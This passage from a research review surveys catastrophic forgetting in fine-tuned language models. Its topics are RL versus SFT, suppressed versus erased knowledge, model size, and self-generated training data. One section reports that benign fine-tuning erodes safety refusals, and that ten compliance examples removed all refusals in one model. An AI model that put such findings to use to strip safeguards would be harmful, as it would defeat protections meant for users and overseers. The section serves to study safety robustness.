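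Critics have described Lai and colleagues' explanation in different ways. Shenfeld and colleagues say Lai's group thinks negative examples protect the model, while Chen and colleagues say the group thinks the protection comes from a particular way of comparing attempts. In a June 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues instead emphasise selective updates. GRPO doesn't update the model when all attempts at a prompt get the same reward, as happens on prompts the model has mastered and on those far beyond its ability. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer in both cases.

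This is compatible with the on-policy account, since rewards can show what the model has mastered only if it makes its own attempts. But the evidence that selective updates are the cause is weak. Lai and colleagues show that prompts with no successful attempts made training unstable, but that is about learning, not forgetting. They also tried removing those prompts before training. If ignoring them protects the model, removing them should have changed little, yet forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. However, the filter removed about half the data, and each result comes from a single run. Also, 1–0 Reinforce doesn't skip prompts the model has mastered, but it caused no more forgetting than GRPO in Shenfeld and colleagues' test.

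On-policy data don't seem to guarantee retention. In the same study, ReMax, an RL method that compares each attempt with the model's most likely answer, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the model reasoned before answering, while SFT lowered it by 16.9. The RL methods also sometimes learned less. On questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. SFT's learning rate was ten times RL's, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference in forgetting came from the data.

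### Whether on-policy RL is enough

In *Simple Recipe Works*, a robotics paper, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy RL prevents forgetting only in combination with other factors. They used GRPO to train large pretrained robot models on a series of manipulation tasks, without special protection for earlier tasks. Success on earlier tasks fell by at most one percentage point on average, and it rose on one of the three benchmarks. Success on tasks outside the training series also improved.

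They attribute this to a combination of on-policy RL, a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Removing any one of the three significantly increased forgetting.

Language-model results partly agree with this. Zhu and colleagues first used LoRA for both methods, and sequential SFT still did badly, so a pretrained model with LoRA isn't enough to prevent forgetting. But Lai and colleagues trained all the weights of their vision-language model with GRPO and saw little forgetting, as did Zhu and colleagues in later RL runs. LoRA may therefore matter more for robot policies than for language models, or more for some tasks than others.

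## Is a forgotten capability erased or only suppressed?

The experiments on off-policy training measure forgetting by test scores, but a score can fall while the model still has the knowledge it needs. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with extra training on code. When asked who was president of the US, the model may answer and then continue with code that contains further answers, so the scoring software can't tell which one to mark. A few worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem, which suggests that much of the knowledge is still there.

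Formatting doesn't explain every drop in accuracy. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on computer-science teaching material and tested it on multiple-choice questions. They counted whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability as the model's answer. The total probability on those letters fell from 100% to between 85% and 91%, so the model's format had drifted. That drift shouldn't affect which letter is most probable, yet accuracy also fell, from 70.9% to between 67.1% and 68.4%.

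If a capability is only suppressed, a developer may be able to restore it cheaply. If it is erased, the model has to learn it again. Researchers have several ways to tell the difference:

- They change the prompt. If the old answers return, the weights still hold them.
- They retrain the model briefly on part of the old material and test it on the rest. Arbitrary facts that were not in the retraining data can return only if the model had kept them.
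- They train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the information from the model's internal activations.
- They remove part of the weight change and check whether the old answers come back.

A positive result from a prompt or probe is more informative than a negative one, because a negative result may only mean that we chose the wrong prompt or probe. Probes can also find information that the model never uses.

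### Treating a prompt as the wrong task

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task a prompt belongs to, while leaving its ability at each task in place. We can write the idea as a mixture over tasks $k$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, k).$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of general questions correctly when it treats them as general questions, and none when it treats them as meal descriptions. If fine-tuning on meals raises the probability that it treats a general question as a meal description from 0 to 0.8, its accuracy on general questions falls from 90% to 18%. Its accuracy on the questions it still treats as general remains 90%, so a prompt that made the task unmistakable would bring overall accuracy back to 90%.

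Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found something very similar in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where they trained models to estimate nutritional values from English meal descriptions. Given the text "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model replied with an amount of carbohydrate. Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of non-food queries as non-food before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards. Tang and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting of instruction following. The task-inference account fits the results at least as well, but they didn't run a test that could distinguish the two explanations.

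Their remedy is to have the fine-tuned model answer first, then give the query and that answer to the original model, which writes the final reply. Across 19 pairs of models and 11 benchmarks, this preserved 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance. It also worked when a query needed both the fine-tuned skill and a general one. On meal descriptions in other languages, the original models replied in the right language 77.3% of the time, the fine-tuned models 1.9% and the combination 73.7%. The combination also kept most of the improvement in the nutritional estimates.

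This repair is useful for anyone who can run two models, but it can't show whether the old skill survives in the fine-tuned model, because the final reply comes from weights that fine-tuning didn't change.

### Facts that come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, got a much clearer answer by retraining. They pretrained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

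They then took models from various points in this training, retrained each on questions about half of the first group, and tested it on the other half. A model from the end of training scored 96%. Nobody can work out an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the model must have kept nearly all of these facts. Zheng and colleagues call such losses spurious forgetting and say the model has lost task alignment, meaning its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

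Some capabilities are general skills rather than arbitrary facts, and retraining might teach such a skill afresh. Comparing the retrained model with a control helps test for this. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports fine-tuning models until they could no longer model stories with a plot twist, then training them on such stories again. The models relearned the skill from fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended with a lower loss.

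Forgotten facts can even return while training continues on new facts alone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, with a separate list of cities, employers and other attributes for each group. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose attributes all came from B's list. Recall of facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly.

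To find the cause, they split the change in the logits for each fact $a$ about group A into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change across all of A's facts about the same attribute, and $v_a(t)$ is the remainder for an individual fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. Early in fine-tuning, every new answer comes from B's list, so training pushes the predictions for everyone towards that list and hides A's answers. The network also rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large shared push shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has begun to learn the new people individually, the push interferes with that learning, and further training removes it.

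The recovery depends heavily on the data. When the new people's attributes came from both lists, the model forgot A and B slowly and steadily, with no recovery. Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model. Its recall of facts it had known beforehand recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared push stays useful and training never reverses it.

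Yet in both cases, most of the old facts were still in the weights. Palit and colleagues removed the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix, which largely restored recall of the old facts but lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is strong evidence of suppression in a pretrained model, although it comes from one small model and from new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones.

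### Fast suppression and slow erasure

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long hidden knowledge lasts, using an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of these expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In their main experiment, every symbol has six possible expansions, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two different symbols, so a reader who knows the rules can always work back from the tokens to the symbols above them.

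They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and trained the model on sequences that used only the rest, for up to ten million steps. There was nothing new to learn and no explicit penalty for using a deleted rule. During this training, they measured three things:

1. How often the model used deleted rules in the sequences it generated.
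2. How similar its internal representation of a text remained when they replaced a permitted expansion with a deleted synonym.
3. How well it predicted a permitted continuation after a context written with deleted rules.

The deleted rules' share of the generated text soon fell from one half to nearly zero, first for the rules that produce neighbouring tokens and last for the rule at the top. But the model could still interpret text that used them. Its representations of the two synonyms remained almost identical, and its predictions after a context with deleted rules stayed close to the best possible. Both deteriorated at about the same time, only after orders of magnitude more training.

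Suppression and erasure also responded differently to the learning rate, $\eta$. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Random steps partly cancel, so the weight moves by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for consistent steps and to $1/\eta^2$ for random ones. Suppression followed the first pattern, and the decay of representations followed the second. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take about ten times as long and erasure about a hundred times as long.

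In a second test that supports this explanation, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before, so continued suppression wasn't causing the decay. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make it start earlier.

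Their results also show that the usual tests can mislead, since neither a failed prompt nor slow relearning proves erasure. A prompt containing deleted rules did not get the model to write with them again, even while it could still read them. Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning, even before the representations had decayed, because the model first had to undo a deeper suppression. Between the two losses, the model still relearned the rules above the lowest level faster than a new model learned them. That advantage had mostly gone by the end, although this comparison used a single run.

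Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in natural language. They pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on text that switched at random between English and French sentences, then trained it on English alone. The model stopped writing in French long before step 100. Its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100, when it became worse at telling coherent sentences from shuffled ones. Retraining before that point restored its French almost at once. After 1,000 steps of English, relearning French took almost as long as teaching it to a model that had seen only English, so much of the French had been erased by then.

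A hundred steps in that experiment came to about 3.3 million tokens, far fewer than many SFT runs use. A model this small may lose its representations sooner than a large one, but ordinary fine-tuning may not always stop before erasure starts. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use one code-formatting style, and saw a similar gap between the two losses only "in limited cases". Their main experiments also narrow the model's inputs, whereas most SFT teaches something new. Palit and colleagues' experiments do add new facts, and the slow loss there seems to come from learning those facts rather than from noise.

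### What tends to go

Common benchmarks cover few of the behaviours that fine-tuning can change. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides these behaviours into three groups. "Can" covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts and reasoning. "Will" covers what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and whether it attempts a task. "How" covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool calls and commitments from earlier in a conversation.

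They fine-tuned seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tested general behaviour on 28 existing benchmarks. The SFT sets had 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field. The table shows some of the changes in score after SFT on the legal data, as a percentage of the original score and averaged within each model family.

| Group | Behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
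|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3 | −11.3 | Little change |
| Will | Covering the relevant points | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Will | Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Will | Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Will | Attempting underspecified tasks | −17.5 | −54.9 | Little change |
| How | Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

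Default behaviour changed most, and the medical models showed the same broad pattern. Some of these changes may be harmless or even welcome, since a lawyer may prefer a short answer without bullet points. The large losses in the "can" category were mainly in other languages, where Llama's performance fell by up to 29.4%. Familiar benchmarks can miss these losses. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its multilingual performance was 16.4% lower.

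The training method mattered more than the specialist subject. In a comparison with matched training conditions, SFT reduced scores by an average of 12.7%, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two given answers, reduced them by less than 3%. The subject doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss, because general instruction data of the same size gave no consistent advantage.

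DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant points rose to 4.8% above the original. We would expect this if SFT had suppressed these behaviours. However, the DPO data contained 126,000 examples, which is enough to teach the model some of these behaviours again. A fall in a "can" score doesn't establish erasure either, because the tests used fixed prompts and a different prompt might have worked better.

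Harmon and colleagues' results make factual knowledge look less secure. Across widely used models, they found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the most on questions about culture and general knowledge. An average score can stay level while a model loses some facts and gains others, so they counted every question that a model got right before training and wrong after it, with a correction for guessing.

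### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Later fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's training to refuse dangerous requests, even if the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca. Harmless data weakened refusals less than examples designed to remove safeguards did. The researchers suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that learning to be helpful might conflict with refusing.

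More recent open models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. After only 200 training steps, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and up to 84.4% afterwards. General instruction data caused most of the increase, while arithmetic problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact.

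Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models could still recognise a harmful request. They trained linear probes on each original model and applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They probed each model at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. The table shows how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained.

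| Median separation remaining | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Just before the answer | 38% | 87% |

The probe worked as well as before at the end of the request in every fine-tuned version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, the representations of harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, most of all for requests the model went on to comply with. Separation at that point was smaller in versions whose refusal had weakened more, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

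This rules out the simplest form of forgetting, in which the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The result was somewhat weaker on requests from other sources, on which the probes had been less accurate to begin with. Versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of those requests. A new probe trained on each fine-tuned model found 67% of the original separation just before the answer, so some of the information there had changed form and some was harder to recover.

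*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment is only a few tokens deep, so that retraining the output layers alone can restore it. Cao and colleagues' results partly fit this claim, since the change appears right where the answer starts. But the change was visible by the middle layers in five of the eight models, so it isn't confined to the output layers.

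Refusal can return quickly. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on ten examples designed to make it obey any request, after which it refused none of the harmful requests in their test. Training on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed refusals into the harmless Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without added refusals, 31.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the worst possible rating. That share was 21.8% with 250 refusals and 22.1% with 1,000, still worse than the original model.

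The loss of refusal looks more like suppression than erasure, but only the model's recognition of harmful requests has clearly survived. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that this recognition exists even before safety training. Safety training adds the link from recognition to refusal, and their probes can't show whether that link is still in the weights. The quick recovery in Zheng and colleagues' test doesn't settle this either, because a model that already recognises harmful requests might learn to refuse them from ten examples even without earlier safety training.

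## Do small models forget more?

The best evidence that small models forget more than large ones comes from models with up to about a billion parameters. Most studies of larger models find no such pattern, and one found that larger models forget more.

### A scaling law for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted one to forgetting. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text, at roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on one of 12 kinds of text, such as arXiv papers, emails, legal documents or code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens,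 and the share of pretraining text mixed into it from zero to 5%. (Mixing in old data is known as replay.)

That made 1,500 runs. In each, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text of the new kind, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pretraining text. The rise follows

$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $p$ the share of replayed text. The other five letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. For arXiv papers, α is 0.74, β is 0.30, $A$ is 1523, $B$ is 544 and $E$ is 0.06. $N$ and $D$ are plain counts, not millions, so with 30 million tokens and no replay the smallest model's predicted rise is

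$$1523 \times \frac{30{,}000{,}000^{0.30}}{41{,}000{,}000^{0.74}} + 0.06 \approx 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68.$$

For the largest model it is 0.05 + 0.06, or 0.11. So the smallest model now assigns a typical token of web text about half the probability it did before, and the largest assigns it about 10% less than before.

With 1% replay, $1+Bp$ is 6.44, and the smallest model's rise drops to 0.22. By this formula, 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.44 times as large. That factor is only 3.6 for legal documents, but about 92 for a set of mathematics problems that look very different from web text. In a typical run, 1% replay used only about 600,000 pretraining tokens and hardly changed the best loss on the new text.

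The effect of size varies between kinds of text too. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the size-dependent part of the rise by 43% for books, where α is 0.81, but by 20% for a collection of web pages, where α is 0.32. The constant $E$ doesn't shrink with size. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the benefit of having lowered it. If they're right, more than half of the largest model's predicted rise is unrelated to the new text.

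The law's average error is 0.49% of the total loss, but it is a larger share of the rise in loss. If the total loss is 3, the error is about 0.015, which is about 2% of a rise of 0.68 and 14% of a rise of 0.11.

Learning rate is also a confound, because a higher rate can increase forgetting by itself. Bethune and colleagues set the fine-tuning rate at a thirtieth of each model's peak pretraining rate, which was about three times as high for the three smallest models as for the two largest. However, when they refitted the law using only the three smallest models, which shared a rate, it still predicted the loss of the two largest with an average error of 0.83%. If the lower rate were the main reason the large models forgot less, the refitted law should have clearly overestimated their forgetting. An error of that size could still hide a modest effect of learning rate.

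### Is there too little room?

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models must split their capacity between old and new text, while large models can learn the new text and keep most of the old. They didn't test this, and their replay results fit poorly with a strict version of it. According to the law, 5% replay brings the smallest model's rise down to 0.11, the same as the largest model's without replay. If replay barely hurts learning of the new text, even the smallest model had enough capacity for most of both. It seems to have forgotten the old text because the loss didn't penalize forgetting it.

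In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested capacity more directly. They cite estimates that transformers store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or 17,000 tokens per parameter, and compared it with a model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter. Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty for any change in their predictions on replayed text. The lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and adjusting the penalty only changed how much it gained in one and lost in the other.

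Two more comparisons support the idea. When Marek and colleagues kept the model size fixed and pretrained for longer, the model forgot more. When they pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. They fine-tuned every model towards the same target loss on Spanish, so learning less doesn't explain why the larger models forgot less. Under a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data. We would expect this if they had run out of room, although long pretraining might also have made them slow to learn.

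A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the matched-loss comparison can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of less pretraining. The fixed-size comparison isolates the amount of pretraining and gives that explanation the cleanest support of any in this debate. But capacity can't fully explain the differences in forgetting, because among models of the same size and pretraining loss, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less.

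Heavy pretraining matters in practice because developers train small models for a very long time to get models that need little compute to run. Marek and colleagues cite figures of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 7 to 20 for the most efficient use of training compute. Bethune and colleagues' models had about 100. A small model that people can download may therefore forget more than the scaling law suggests, and much of the extra forgetting would come from its long pretraining. A large model with as many tokens per parameter might also forget more.

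Replay had a larger effect than size in these experiments as well. Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own replay text from only a start-of-document marker. This replay eliminated forgetting in a 2-million-parameter model that learned four simple tasks in sequence, such as adding and sorting digits. In a larger set of runs, which trained models of several sizes on mathematical text, a strong penalty on real pretraining text removed most of the forgetting at every size. Marek and colleagues used much more replay than Bethune and colleagues, with one replayed sequence for every four new ones by default.

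Their only test at the billion-parameter scale used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary SFT lowered its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty on self-generated text prevented almost all of that loss. Llama's pretraining data aren't public, so they also tried pretraining data from another developer. The KL penalty worked equally well on that text, but ordinary next-token training on it caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second new distribution. Most of the other models had at most 46 million parameters, so they haven't shown a hard capacity limit at the sizes that developers usually fine-tune.

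### Overlap between tasks

In 2022, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer linked the way larger models represent different tasks to their resistance to forgetting. If the representations overlap less, training on one task should disturb the others less.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured something similar in small image networks. They trained each network first on images with random labels, then mostly on correct ones. After each phase they listed the most active units, then calculated the share of all listed units that appeared on both lists. This overlap generally fell as the networks got wider, although under the strictest definition of "most active" it rose again in the largest. Small networks also learned the correct labels less well than networks of the same size that had started with them, but the order hardly mattered for large networks.

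This supports the idea that larger networks use more separate units for new material, but it concerns how well they learn the later data. Networks of every size ended with low accuracy on the early random labels, so low overlap did not prevent forgetting. Random labels are an unusual thing to remember, though, and the second phase included some training on a different set of them, which may have overwritten the first. Nobody has shown in language models that lower overlap causes less forgetting.

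### Small students and strong teachers

Distillation gives small models a further disadvantage, because the demonstrations come from a much stronger model. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a strong teacher's reasoning is often too long for a small student and skips steps that the student needs. They graded arithmetic problems by how often each of two students, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, solved them in 64 attempts. For a fixed number of training tokens, the students did best when they trained first on medium problems, solved 25% to 75% of the time, and then on hard ones. This order beat training on any single level of difficulty and training on a mixture.

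Their remedy is to rewrite the teacher's solutions to the hard problems. A judge model scores each step for how much the solution depends on it and how abruptly it follows from the steps before. The student's average loss on the step is a third score. The method then expands important steps that come too abruptly, shortens redundant ones, and drops those that are both unimportant and hard to follow. If the student assigns low probability to an important step, the method simplifies the wording and adds an extra training example for that step.

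Training on an unfamiliar teacher's text could plausibly cause more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget more when fine-tuning moves them further from the base model on the new task, and a student that gives the teacher's text low probability has further to move. But He and colleagues' case concerns learning, and a proper test would vary the teacher while keeping the student's size fixed, then measure what the student forgets. The closest evidence so far suggests the opposite, since one of Chen and colleagues' small Llama models forgot more after SFT on its own answers than on a much larger model's. Unfamiliar teachers also can't explain Bethune and colleagues' scaling law, which came from training on ordinary documents.

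### Larger models that forgot as much or more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that forgetting got worse with size. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-tuned model, on five writing tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and composing headlines. Their measure is the percentage fall from the starting score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU it rose steadily, from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4% for the largest. The scores before and after training suggest a simple reason:

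| BLOOMZ parameters | MMLU, before → after | Reading comprehension, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 42.7% → 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 48.3% → 31.4% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% |

Both tests have four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. On MMLU, the smallest model began barely above that level, so its score had almost no room to fall. All four models ended close to the guessing level, as Luo and colleagues point out. Reading comprehension scores had more room to fall, and if we count only accuracy above guessing, the trend reverses. The smallest model lost about 81% of that accuracy and the largest about 66%. The largest model also finished with the best score on both tests.

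Their results also show how much forgetting can differ between models of the same size. LLaMA and Alpaca both have 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca is LLaMA after general instruction tuning. LLaMA fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca fell from 39.3% to 29.9%. By Luo and colleagues' measure, these two models differ more in forgetting than the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models do.

Shenfeld and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that larger models forget less, though it reports the opposite. They found no effect of size themselves when they repeated their SFT runs on chemistry questions with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general skills, but at every size, models trained to high accuracy in chemistry got substantially worse on the earlier benchmarks.

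*CapTrack* covers a wider range of model sizes, from 4 to 80 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across the behaviours they tested. In nearly all the exceptions, smaller models did worse. The smaller the model, the more accuracy it lost in citing sources. Small and medium models lost the most in mathematics and developed the strongest tendency to refuse underspecified tasks.

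However, that study didn't isolate the effect of size, because its size groups contained different model families. The small group had a Qwen and a Gemma, the medium group had a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama, and the large group had a Qwen and a Llama. Qwen models generally forgot less than the other two families, so differences between the groups partly reflect the families in each. The largest Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 80 billion parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether to measure its size by total or active parameters.

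### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they measured and in how long they trained each model:

| Study | Parameters | Measure of forgetting | When training stopped | Larger models forgot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Loss on pretraining text | At the best loss on new text | Less |
| Marek and colleagues | Mostly up to 46 million | Loss on pretraining text | Often at a fixed loss on new text | Less |
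| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Benchmark accuracy | After three passes per task | More |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Benchmark accuracy | After one or two passes, with settings varied | About the same |
| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion | Scores on 28 benchmarks | After one pass | No consistent trend |

The two studies in which larger models forgot less both measured loss. Loss can reveal damage in a model too weak for benchmarks. A 41-million-parameter model would probably be guessing on MMLU both before and after fine-tuning, so its accuracy would show no forgetting. Accuracy is closer to what users care about, and it can fall because a model's output format or habits have changed, even if its predictions on web text stay much the same.

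Even if we measure forgetting only by loss, whether small models forget more depends on how we express the increase. Bethune and colleagues calculate that their smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, a much larger share than the big models. But pretraining a big model takes so much more compute that its smaller share amounted to more hours of computing. A developer concerned about how much pretraining compute fine-tuning might waste could therefore conclude that large models have the bigger problem.

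Learning rates may also help explain why the results differ. Luo and colleagues used the same rate for every size, and Thede and colleagues used one training configuration for all seven models. Large models often need a lower rate than small ones, so a shared setting could hide an advantage of larger models, while the lower rate Bethune and colleagues used for their largest models could exaggerate one. Shenfeld and colleagues handled this best by comparing the best trade-offs from many settings, but they tested only one task and one model family, over less than a fivefold range of sizes. Retuning SFT on a 14-billion-parameter model would show more directly how much of the forgetting at that size comes from the settings.

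The range of sizes may matter most, because the scaling law predicts that the benefit of size fades as models grow. If we extend the formula for arXiv papers well beyond the models it was fitted to, 30 million tokens without replay would raise the loss of a 3-billion-parameter model by about 0.09 and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by about 0.07. Such a small difference would be hard to detect with benchmarks, so Shenfeld and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the law.

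Their models still lost a good deal of accuracy at all three sizes, which seems too much to result from such small predicted changes in loss on web text. If the extrapolation is roughly right, changes in format or default behaviour are a more likely cause of most of the drop than limited model capacity. Extra parameters do little to prevent such changes.

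## What does training on the model's own attempts fix, and what does it cost?

Demonstrations rarely cover the situations that a student's own mistakes create, and training on them can move the student far from the base model. A developer can address both problems by training the student on text it wrote itself. Generating that text takes compute, and the developer needs a way to separate good attempts from bad ones.

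| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | When the student writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered answers | Student | Its own correct answers | Once, before training |
| Regenerated SFT | Student | Its own correct answers | At the start of each epoch |
| Expert corrections | Student, then expert | The expert's actions | Once, before training |
| On-policy distillation | Student | A teacher's probabilities for each token | During training or in rounds |
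| Self-distillation fine-tuning | Student | Probabilities from a copy that sees a demonstration | At every step |
| RL | Student | A reward for each attempt | At every step |

### Filtered answers, generated once or every epoch

The simplest method is rejection sampling, or SFT on the base model's own correct answers. In October 2026, *Is it RL or Data?* tested this on puzzles in which the model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers in several steps, then gives a result such as a count or a median. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 192 answers to each of 100 training problems of mixed difficulty. Removing wrong answers and duplicates left 7,961 of the 19,200.

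SFT on these answers raised test accuracy only from 67.3% to 69.6%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that filtering keeps more answers to problems the model can already solve. About a third of the training problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the remaining answers, and the model produced no correct answer to five problems. SFT helped more when the software drew tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But RL that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%, so SFT's gain may have come from better formatting.

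SFT on a fixed set of the model's own answers had caused severe forgetting, so Chen and colleagues also had the current model write a new set at the start of each epoch. They tested this on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on IFEval or MMLU. It matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also reduced forgetting.

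We would expect this if the student forgets partly because it memorises the wording of fixed answers, which is harder when the answers change every epoch. Generating the student's text once per epoch is also more efficient than generating it at every step. However, Chen and colleagues' main comparison left out the Llama models, which had forgotten far more than the Qwen models under ordinary SFT.

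### Letting an expert take over

A student's correct answers can't show it how to escape from a situation it always fails in. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, bring in a stronger model for this. Their agents fix bugs in software, and the method works as follows:

1. The software picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
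2. The student works on a bug until that turn.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task. It sees the full history, but nobody tells it that another model wrote the first part.
4. The developer discards attempts that fail the project's tests, and those in which the agent repeats itself too much.
5. SFT runs on the expert's turns only, with the student's turns as context.

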